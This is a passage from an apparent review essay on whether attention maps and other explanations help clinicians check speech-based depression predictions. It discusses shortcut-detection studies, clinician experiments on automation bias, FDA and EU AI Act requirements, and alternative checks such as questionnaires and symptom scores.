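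Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they were much less reliable for a blurred background, which has no obvious location or edge. When a picture contained no tag, its map gave little sign that the model was faulty, so someone who inspected only those pictures would miss the problem. The maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that didn't use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

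| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues rightly conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty models. The heatmaps did make people more cautious, lowering the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 while leaving that of the sound model at 4. The only group that rejected the shortcut model had been warned and also saw scores for named concepts, a method that requires someone to name the suspicious concept first.

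In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps contain evidence of shortcuts at all. The team trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model had produced it. The classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contain evidence of shortcuts, but Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see it. The method also needs many models already known to be faulty, which a hospital won't have.

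A highlighted cue isn't proof of a shortcut either. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the training pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. The network trained on the first version used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

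Clark and colleagues tested five explanation methods, and all of them highlighted the watermark for all three networks, including the one that had never seen it in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the map highlighted that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues argue that the maps mostly respond to whatever stands out, much as an edge detector does. They used absolute scores and didn't test gradient-weighted attention, so the Edinburgh maps may do better. But those maps could have the same problem, because a slammed door stands out on a spectrogram even more than a voice does, and a voice stands out at least as much as a watermark does on a photograph.

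Shortcuts made of words may be easier to find. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted such shortcuts in text classifiers. Several popular methods for finding them did badly even on simple ones, while a method others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The choice of method therefore matters, and nobody seems to have made this comparison for speech models.

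A model trained until its suspicious maps look right may still rely on the wrong cues. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with planted shortcuts and penalised them for highlighting anything except the object. The maps improved by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer worked rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. If the Edinburgh group penalised its model for highlighting background noise, the nurse might get a more convincing map from a model that still used the noise.

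### Checks on a whole dataset

According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), most people who look for shortcuts with heatmaps inspect them one picture at a time and assume that the cue is visible. But some cues aren't visible to people. Networks can tell a person's sex from a brain scan, for instance, though clinicians generally can't identify the features needed to do so. Another approach is to compare maps across a dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring patterns and checks which groups contain most of the errors. Burdisso and colleagues' plot of keywords across all interviews is similar. A highlighted question about therapy looks reasonable in any one interview, and only the full set shows that the model focuses on the same few questions every time.

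Someone still has to decide whether a recurring cue is legitimate, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that this is difficult without knowledge of the field. For example, a psychiatrist would have to judge whether a question about therapy is a legitimate cue.

The simplest check that doesn't need an attention map is to train a model on input that shouldn't be enough to predict depression, such as the interviewer's side of an interview. The baseline is a program that always returns the more common label, since that alone can produce a respectable score. If the interviewer-only model clearly beats this baseline, the questions contain information about the label, and any model that receives them may be using it. A quicker version is to take a model trained on patients and run it on the interviewers' voices, as Liu and colleagues did.

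The Edinburgh group could also train a model on silence alone, by joining the stretches of each video in which nobody speaks and cutting the joined clips to the same length. Equal lengths matter because the total amount of silence might be a real sign of depression. If the model still separated the two groups, the likely reason would be the room, the microphone or background music. Breathing and sighs would also need to be ruled out, because they can remain in "silent" audio and may be related to mood.

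When a map suggests that a model relies on a particular cue, a developer can test this by adding the cue to other inputs. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if adding the tag switched more than 85% of its other predictions to the tagged class. For speech, a developer could mix a refrigerator's hum into recordings that the model classifies as "normal" and count how many change to "depressed". This would distinguish a model that uses the hum from one whose map merely highlights it.

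Testing a model on another collection of recordings is the most general check, because nobody has to guess which wrong cue the model relies on. Speakers, rooms, microphones and labels all change at once, so researchers can't tell from the result alone which change caused a bad score, such as the below-chance scores that Polak and colleagues found on unseen collections.

A good result can also mislead if the two collections share a shortcut. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC use much the same questions, so a model that had learned to rely on Ellie's follow-ups in one could do well on the other. ANDROIDS would be a harder test because it has another language, different questions and clinicians' diagnoses, but only a model that works from sound could be tested on it without translation.

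## How clinicians judge predictions when shown explanations

Nobody seems to have tested whether attention maps help clinicians tell right speech-based depression predictions from wrong ones. Neither of the Edinburgh papers reports a study with clinicians, so the claim that the maps let clinicians verify predictions rests on the researchers' own reading of the maps. The closest evidence comes from a pilot study of a different kind of map for speech, and from larger experiments on antidepressants, X-rays and brain scans.

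### Ten students and four recordings

*A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) tested a web page that displays depression predictions from a network trained to recognise vowels. The network bases each prediction on a group of 21 utterances. The page shows the predicted probability, how much each utterance contributed, and a spectrogram with the most influential zones in white. These highlights come from Grad-CAM, not from attention weights.

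Ten graduate students, six of them in clinical psychology, each listened to four interviews from DAIC-WOZ and decided whether the interviewee had depression. Three had only the sound and subtitles, three also saw the predicted probability, and four also saw the probability and the highlights.

The students who saw the highlights reported the least mental effort but found the page the hardest to use. They reported less trust in the program than the probability-only group when asked after each recording, but more when asked at the end of the session. Each group had three or four people, so one unusual person could change an average a lot, and Feng ran no significance tests.

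Feng asked for a decision on each recording but doesn't report how many decisions were right. Readers could have learned little about verification from that number anyway, because the program's output agreed with the PHQ-8 score for all four recordings. A student who accepted every prediction without looking at the highlights would have matched all four scores.

The students' comments are more informative than the averages. Several struggled with the spectrogram, and one said she would need much more practice to understand it. The tutorial had taught them that very dark or very light areas, or uneven energy across frequencies, may be linked to depression. To use these patterns, people also need to know how often they appear in healthy speakers.

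Another student found it odd that the program gave a probability of 0.65 while the speaker was discussing something positive. She was judging the prediction by what the speaker said, whereas the network had learned from how the vowels sounded. She couldn't have told from the page whether her objection was a good reason to doubt the prediction or whether the network had picked up something in the voice that the words didn't convey.

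### Psychiatrists given good and bad advice

The best evidence from mental health concerns treatment rather than diagnosis. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made 17 choices: five without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one.

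The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as the output of machine-learning models, which let them control when the advice was wrong. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The researchers used drugs with the top score as good recommendations and drugs with the lowest score as bad ones, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

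Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with one of three kinds. The "placebo" explanation only stated that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The third kind gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The table shows the clinicians' average scores. Without any advice, they averaged 0.357.

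| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Bad recommendations made the clinicians' choices significantly worse, lowering their scores by 0.058 on average. Good recommendations raised scores by an average of 0.027, which was not a significant improvement. Because there were two good recommendations for every bad one, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it. The Edinburgh sound-only model has a similar ratio of right to wrong flags on its development set. In screening, where most flags would be wrong, the same pattern would do more harm than good.

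The feature explanation is the one most like an attention map, since it points to parts of the input without arguing that they support the recommendation. When the advice was bad, it had the lowest score, and the only one significantly below the score without advice. The data don't establish that highlighting features is worse than giving advice with no explanation. The two scores, 0.262 with highlighted features and 0.298 with no explanation, have wide, overlapping confidence intervals (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345), and Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. In their study, no kind of explanation clearly protected clinicians from bad advice.

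The clinicians' confidence barely changed across conditions. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with good advice and 3.62 with bad advice. They rated the bad recommendations as slightly less helpful than the good ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they may have suspected a problem, but not strongly enough to keep their scores from falling.

Clinicians also often under-relied on the recommendations. Always choosing the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, nearly twice what clinicians scored when shown the same advice. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, which is a good reason not to treat usefulness ratings as evidence of use.

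This experiment differs from checking a depression label in several ways. The clinicians read short descriptions and couldn't ask the patient anything, whereas a nurse checking a label can. Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn over time how far to trust any one model. The low scores without advice suggest that experts disagree a good deal about which antidepressant is best. A diagnosis is probably only somewhat easier to agree on.

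### Studies in which the explanations helped

Experiments outside mental health have found somewhat more benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one example, but the researchers tested only correct advice, and they acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. If advice is always right, an explanation that makes people more willing to follow it will raise their accuracy, even if they stop thinking about whether the advice is right.

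*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on faulty models. In it, 457 hospital clinicians used written cases to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model, and some were shown with highlighted chest X-rays that might have revealed the bias. The clinicians' accuracy without predictions was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

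| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did slightly better with the highlighted images in both rows. For the biased model, though, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and clinicians still did far worse than they would have with no program. Verification would matter most when the model is biased, but the explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

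*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a similar result for brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans, first without help, then with a program's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. Only the first increase was statistically significant. If the surgeons saw the same scans each time, practice may explain some of the improvement.

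The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM maps, but it didn't test how this trust affected their decisions. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw explanations from either of two methods that highlight important regions. The participants weren't medical experts, so we don't know whether doctors would respond the same way.

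These studies give some reason to hope that an attention map might add a little to a good prediction, but much less reason to expect it to help clinicians spot a bad one.

### Why a wrong prediction can come with a convincing map

Psychologists and regulators use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. With a depression program, a nurse makes the first error when she accepts a false alarm, and the second when the program labels a depressed patient "not depressed" and she moves on to the next patient.

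An explanation can make over-reliance worse because clinicians can easily confirm the wrong thing. Suppose a nurse sees "depressed" above a patient's recording and the words "not sleeping" highlighted below it. She plays the sentence and hears him say that he isn't sleeping. This feels a lot like checking the label, but she has confirmed only that the highlighted words are in the recording, which would be true whether or not he is depressed.

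Similarly, the four features in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment were real items from the patient's history, and they would have been just as accurate if a different drug had been recommended. A clinician who checked the description would have found all four, even when the recommendation was bad.

Attention maps are especially likely to seem convincing for depression because so many ordinary complaints count as symptoms. Most people who talk about their lives for a few minutes will mention being tired, sleeping badly, or not getting round to something. A program that always highlights the gloomiest few sentences will nearly always find something that sounds like evidence. A clinician who knows a lot about depression may even be at greater risk of being misled, since she can think of a good medical reason for almost anything the map highlights.

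A nurse needs an attention map that lowers her trust when a prediction is wrong, so higher trust is a poor goal for the map's designers. A satisfaction survey can't show whether a map lowers trust in wrong predictions.

### What would have to be measured

By the counts inferred earlier, the sound-only Edinburgh model raised 88 flags on its development set, and 60 of them were right. A nurse who accepts every flag will therefore be right 68% of the time. A map could improve on that by helping her reject some or all of the 28 wrong flags.

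Now suppose she looks at the map for each flag and accepts only the flags whose maps look plausible. The result depends on how often the maps look plausible when the flag is right and how often they look plausible when it is wrong. Nobody has measured either rate for this model, so the rates in this table are invented.

| Maps that look plausible | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Accepted flags that are right |
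|---|---|---|---|
| No map, every flag accepted | 60 | 28 | 68% |
| 90% of right flags, 80% of wrong ones | 54 | 22.4 | 71% |
| 90% of right flags, 20% of wrong ones | 54 | 5.6 | 91% |

In the middle row, looking at 88 maps raises the share of correct flags by less than three percentage points. The nurse also turns away six correctly flagged people to avoid between five and six false alarms. That is a poor trade-off for a screening program, because missing someone with depression is usually worse than asking a healthy person a few extra questions. In the bottom row, she turns away the same six people but avoids about 22 false alarms.

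The maps for right flags look equally good in both cases. All the difference comes from the wrong flags, which is easier to see if the calculation uses odds:

odds that an accepted flag is right = (right flags / wrong flags) × (plausible rate for right flags / plausible rate for wrong flags)

The first factor is 60/28, or about 2.1. With rates of 90% and 80%, the second factor is 1.125, so the odds rise only slightly, to about 2.4 to 1. With rates of 90% and 20%, it is 4.5, and the odds rise to about 9.6 to 1. If both rates are the same, the second factor is 1 and the map does not change the odds, even if every map looks excellent.

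Deng and colleagues published only one true positive, which is far too few to estimate the rate for correct flags and provides no data on the rate for incorrect ones.

Studies with more cases can have the same gap. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts in Alzheimer's disease judged five predictions along with the program's explanations. The published counts work out to 11 people judging five cases each. In 71% of their answers they accepted both the prediction and the explanation, in 14% they accepted only the prediction, and in 15% they thought the prediction was wrong. The researchers had selected only correct predictions, so the 71% is a useful estimate of how often experts accept a correct prediction and its explanation, but the study did not measure how often they accept a wrong one. If they would also have accepted 71% of wrong predictions,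 the explanations did not help them tell the two apart.

The same calculation is less encouraging for a general population. In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, the sound-only model flagged 41 people correctly and 386 wrongly. If the maps look plausible for 90% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones, the share of accepted flags that are correct rises from about 10% to 11%. If they look plausible for 90% and 20%, it rises to 32%. Even with these very good hypothetical maps, there would be about two wrong flags for every correct one. The maps would still be useful, because the nurse would interview about 114 people instead of 427 and miss only four of the depressed people the model had flagged.

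If clinicians found the maps for 22 of the 28 wrong flags plausible, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 60% to 90%. Narrowing that to five points either way would take about 250 wrong flags, but 28 would be a good start and enough to tell a rate of 80% from one of 20%.

### How to run the missing study

Plausibility ratings are not enough to show that attention maps help, because a clinician might do just as well by listening to the recording and ignoring the map. A study needs at least three groups of clinicians: one given the recordings, one given the recordings and labels, and one given the recordings, labels and maps. Comparing the last two groups would isolate what the maps add. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* used this kind of design in radiology, randomly assigning 101 physicians to diagnose cases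 without advice, with plain advice from a language model, or with advice in one of two more detailed formats.

The recordings should include known proportions of false alarms and missed cases, and the clinicians shouldn't know which are which. The correct answers should come from diagnostic interviews, not from labels like D-Vlog's.

It would also help to include some fake maps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) replaced the explanations for a program's suggested insulin doses with faulty ones, made by shuffling which feature went with which contribution. Experts reviewed the faulty explanations to exclude any that might describe a rare but real case, and the clinicians weren't told about them. For speech, a researcher could keep the label "depressed" but highlight words and sounds at random. If clinicians accept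 the label just as often with the random map, the real map's content isn't influencing them, even if they report otherwise in a survey.

Finally, the researchers should count how many decisions changed. Suppose a clinician would have judged 70 of 100 people correctly without the map and judges 72 correctly with it. The clinician could have corrected two mistakes, or corrected 15 and made 13 new ones. A clinic might accept the first result but want to know much more about the second.

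### What US law asks

US law has its own standard for what counts as a clinician checking a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 statute exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, and FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

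To be exempt, a program must meet all four of these criteria, which FDA lists near the start of the guidance:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
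4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

A program that analyses the sound of a voice almost certainly fails the first criterion, however good its attention maps are, although the maps seem well suited to the fourth. FDA gives the example of software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection by analysing sound waves from people coughing or reciting certain sentences. It classes this software as a device because it analyses a signal or pattern, doesn't work from medical information, and returns a specific diagnosis. The same reasons apply to software that diagnoses depression from speech. Such a program can still reach the market, but under FDA oversight.

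A program that received only a written transcript would be more likely to meet the first criterion. The label would still be a problem, because FDA distinguishes between offering options for a professional to consider and returning a specific diagnostic output. A list of possible reasons for a patient's poor sleep and tiredness, including depression, would fit the exemption better than the single word "depressed".

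Even for programs that can't qualify, FDA's reading of the fourth criterion is a useful guide to what an independent review requires beyond a map. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the program, describe the data well enough for professionals to judge whether it represents their own patients, and report the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected input. For the Edinburgh models, a nurse would learn that the training data were YouTube diaries labelled by students, and that the program ignores everything after the 42nd sentence. I suspect these two facts would improve her judgment more than most attention maps would.

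Two of FDA's examples show how strict the fourth criterion can be. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced the recommendation, and an attention map might help with that. It also fails because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the input or describe the independence of the validation data. The other program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because users can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

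FDA also counts urgency against a program, because a professional in a hurry can't properly review its output. Depression screening is seldom that urgent, although a disclosure of suicidal thoughts would be. The agency notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their design meets the fourth criterion, but that is far from showing that professionals catch the program's mistakes.

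### What EU law asks, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. This would normally cover a program sold to help diagnose depression. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, among other things, its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that a person can oversee the system effectively. That person must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result.

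An attention map could help a developer meet these duties, but neither article addresses whether an explanation reflects what the model used or whether it helps clinicians make better decisions. A map that looked plausible for correct and incorrect flags alike would make the output seem easier to interpret but worsen automation bias. Regulators would presumably object, but they would need data on wrong predictions to detect the problem.

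These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's first annex, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, the date is 2 December 2027.

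The duties could also be reduced before they apply, because the amended Act lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that would go further by moving medical devices from Section A of the annex to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 13 and 14 aren't among them. If the proposal became law, what a clinician must be able to check about a depression program would depend mainly on the rules for medical devices.

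## Other ways to check a depression prediction

A nurse who sees "depressed" above the man's recording could ask him the PHQ-8 questions instead of starting with the attention map. A developer could also give her a model built on named measurements, a score for each symptom, a confidence score, or a record of the mistakes the model tends to make. The table compares these checks using the four questions from the first section.

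| Check | Shows what the model used? | Can a clinician recognise it? | Tests whether it is a sign of depression in this person? | Separates right predictions from wrong ones? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or interview | No | No | Yes, if it covers the symptom | Yes | Time for every patient |
| Named measurements | Limits what it can use | Some of them | No | Untested | Possibly lower accuracy |
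| Symptom scores | Not by themselves | Yes | Only if someone has validated each score | Untested | Reference ratings for each symptom |
| Confidence score | No | No | No | Partly | No label for uncertain cases |
| Error profile | No | No | No | Partly, for groups of patients | Interviews with hundreds of people |

### Asking the patient

A questionnaire or an interview tests whether the prediction is correct. Both work for any program, without access to the model's weights. They don't explain why the program made the prediction, but the reason matters more to a developer who wants to fix the program than to the patient.

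Checking a prediction against interviews and standard scales takes the work that speech-based screening was supposed to save. These methods remain the gold standard, but they are also open to reporting bias and disagreement between raters, as Muntean-Codrea and colleagues note.

The earlier example of 1,000 adults, 50 of them depressed, roughly shows how much of the saving would remain. The sound-only Edinburgh model flags 427 people. Suppose they all fill in the PHQ-8, and a clinician interviews those who score 10 or more. The alternative is to skip the speech program and give everyone the PHQ-8. Both columns use the 86% detection and 86% clearance rates reported for a cut-off of 10.

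| | Speech program, then PHQ-8 | PHQ-8 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 427 | 1,000 |
| Interviews | 89 | 176 |
| Depressed people found | 35 | 43 |
| Depressed people missed | 15 | 7 |

The speech program halves the number of interviews but misses twice as many depressed people. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the program's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's. Someone who is exhausted and grieving but not depressed may both sound depressed and score above 10. A clinic could also reduce interviews by raising the questionnaire's cut-off, without buying any software.

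A questionnaire is cheap, so a speech program is most useful where patients wouldn't otherwise get one, which may be common. The company Kintsugi claims, in slides on the FDA's website, that only 4% of US primary care visits include screening for depression and anxiety. Its program analysed 20 seconds of speech, and the company says it compared the results with SCID-5, a standard clinician interview, in a prospective, double-blind study. SCID-5 interviews are a much better reference than D-Vlog's labels. Kintsugi has announced that it is closing its commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source.

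Clinics also need to interview some people whom the program didn't flag. In the example, 9 of the 573 unflagged people are depressed, and interviewing only the flagged people would miss them.

### Models built on named measurements

A developer can give the model a short list of measurements, such as how long the patient takes to answer, instead of a spectrogram. The prediction can then depend only on those measurements.

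Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, built models of this kind on the extended DAIC-WOZ interviews. They combined three types of classifier with five lists of 15 measurements, including one random list. The best of the 15 systems, a neural network whose list came from LIME, classified 82% of the test participants correctly. The others classified between 64% and 72% correctly. For comparison, about 69% of participants are labelled "not depressed".

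The test set had 54 people, so 82% accuracy means about 44 correct predictions. Calling everyone "not depressed" would get about 37 right. The 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 54 runs from about 69% to 90%. Estevez and colleagues also picked the best of 15 systems by their test results, so luck probably raised its score a bit.

The most important measurement on the winning list was the delay before answering a question. A nurse can hear this delay, and it also had the strongest link with severity in the timing study described earlier. But nine of the 15 measurements are statistics of cepstral coefficients, which describe the shape of the sound spectrum from moment to moment. A nurse can't hear the second most important measurement, the average acceleration of the sixth coefficient. Background noise can also alter these coefficients, so the refrigerator might still influence the label.

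Because of the interviewer bias in DAIC-WOZ, Estevez and colleagues also built each system from Ellie's speech and compared its errors with those of the version built from the participants' speech. A system passed if the two versions performed differently. Most did, and the researchers conclude that their framework doesn't exploit the interviewer's voice. The check is too lenient to support this conclusion, because all three systems with random measurements also passed, although they were no better than always giving the more common label. Reporting whether the Ellie versions beat that baseline would be more informative.

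In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) used 82 measurements of voice and wording on five collections of recordings. The AUC for depression was 0.88 on ANDROIDS, 0.73 on a Chinese collection called EATD, and 0.63 on both DAIC-WOZ and recordings of about 200 people from a digital mental health platform. The platform recordings are probably closest to how a clinic would use such a program. For four of the collections, they compared their F1 scores with those of neural networks in earlier papers.

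| Collection | Named measurements | Earlier neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ANDROIDS (depression) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| EATD (depression) | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| StressID (stress) | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Neural networks did better on all three depression datasets and worse on stress. The figures come from different papers, so some of the gaps may be due to differences in how each team split its data.

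Some of the 82 measurements are less transparent than their names suggest. One is a sarcasm score from a separate neural network that is correct about 70% of the time. A nurse who reads that a patient's sarcasm score was high has no more idea how it was produced than she had with the original label.

### Readable models or larger ones

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which Deng and colleagues cite, Rudin (2019) argues for using interpretable models instead. A separate explanation can misdescribe the model, and a sufficiently simple model doesn't need one. Suppose a program adds one point for each second a patient takes to answer and one for every five pauses per minute, and flags totals above 6. A nurse could work out the score herself and see which measurement pushed it over the limit. She would still need to find out whether the patient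 was slow because of depression or because he was translating from another language.

The case for larger models is that they can learn from vast amounts of speech before they are trained on any depression labels, and can pick up cues that nobody thought to list. The depression results from Lyberatos and colleagues give this some support.

But neither study really tests Rudin's advice. The winning network in the study by Estevez and colleagues has 15 inputs and two layers of 1,024 units, which adds up to more than a million weights. Lyberatos and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both teams relied on LIME and SHAP to find out which measurements mattered, and these are the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin wants to avoid.

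A fair test would compare a short points score with the Edinburgh model on the same new speakers. If the Edinburgh model were right about two more people in every hundred, the points score would probably be the better choice. If it were right about 20 more, a clinic might reasonably accept a model it can't interpret and spend the effort on interviews.

### A score for each symptom

A single "depressed" label gives a nurse little idea of what to ask. A program that scored slowed movement and poor concentration separately would be more useful, if the scores measured those symptoms.

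Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection*, map acoustic measurements to symptoms in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. *IHearYou* (2025), which describes the same framework, gives the layers. Pitch, for example, becomes pitch range, then "monopitch", then evidence for a symptom. The program calculates the scores in four steps:

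1. It expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations from the average, capped at three either way.
2. It reverses signs where necessary, so that a higher number always counts towards the symptom.
3. It smooths the score over successive ten-second windows, so that one long pause doesn't trigger an alarm.
4. It counts a symptom as present if its score passes a threshold, and reports support for depression if at least five of the nine DSM-5 symptoms are present, including low mood or loss of interest.

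This framework can assess only four of its nine symptoms from speech. The rule requires five, so the program can never report support for depression from speech alone. Länzlinger and colleagues acknowledge that assessing symptoms such as changes in sleep and appetite requires other kinds of data.

Two of the four symptoms, slowed or restless movement and poor concentration, were tested on 64 DAIC-WOZ participants. The associations with flatter pitch, longer pauses and slower speech were all in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is a reasonable start for work in progress, but it doesn't validate the scores.

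The framework also uses the same measurement for several symptoms. A narrow pitch range raises the scores for both low mood and loss of interest. A nurse who sees both scores raised might think she has two pieces of evidence when both come from the same pitch measurement.

Researchers have done more work on checking depression predictions from text than from speech. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained models to detect depressive symptoms in Reddit posts and quote the passages that contain them. Two psychologists and a speech therapist each judged 209 passages quoted by one model. They found 73%, 53% and 77% of the passages relevant, and only 86 passages were rated relevant by all three.

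The model had correctly identified 209 posts, so the experts apparently saw no passages from false alarms. The reference labels are also annotations of sentences, and no clinician had examined the writers. The model can therefore learn to recognise a sentence about sleeplessness without anyone knowing whether the writer has a sleep problem.

The overall scores can also hide serious failures. When Bao and colleagues trained that model on one collection and tested it on another with a wider range of symptoms, it scored 0.89 but found only 35 of the 72 posts with symptoms. The score stayed high because the other 359 posts had no symptoms.

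In *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues (2023) build the symptoms from the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire into the network. Their text model has nine cross-attention blocks, one for each question, and displays the attention in each block as an explanation. They argue that this makes the clinical guideline part of the model's reasoning.

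Giving each block a question about one symptom makes the display easier to read. But the training described in the paper rewards the model for the right final label, so the block that receives the question about sleep can still pick up information about something else. A developer could test this by masking every mention of sleep in a post. If the sleep block tracks sleep, its contribution should fall, and the contributions of the other eight blocks should change much less.

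A symptom score needs the same validation as the overall label. For sleep, this means comparing the score with what a clinician concludes after asking about sleep, in people with and without depression. Without this check, the program's nine symptom scores may all be measuring general distress rather than separate symptoms.

### Confidence and cases without a label

A program can also return no label when it is unsure. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models on transcripts in which 3,699 people described a happy memory and a distressing one. The model assigns a probability to every possible PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. If the probabilities for scores at or above the cut-off total 0.80 and the rest total 0.20, the label is "depressed" and the confidence is the difference, 0.60.

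With a PHQ-9 cut-off of 5, which includes much milder symptoms than the usual 10, the AUC was 0.789 overall and 0.904 for cases with a confidence above 0.95. With a cut-off of 10, the overall AUC was 0.835. The table shows how many of the 740 test cases remain at each confidence level. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Minimum confidence | Cases that get a label | Accuracy for those cases | Accuracy for the rest |
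|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 72.8% | – |
| 0.5 | 501 | 80.0% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 85 | 92.9% | 70% |

At the highest level, the program confidently labels only 85 people (11.5%) and leaves the other 655 for the clinic to assess. That may still be worthwhile if many of those 85 need help soon, but it saves the clinic much less work than one might expect from the AUC of 0.904.

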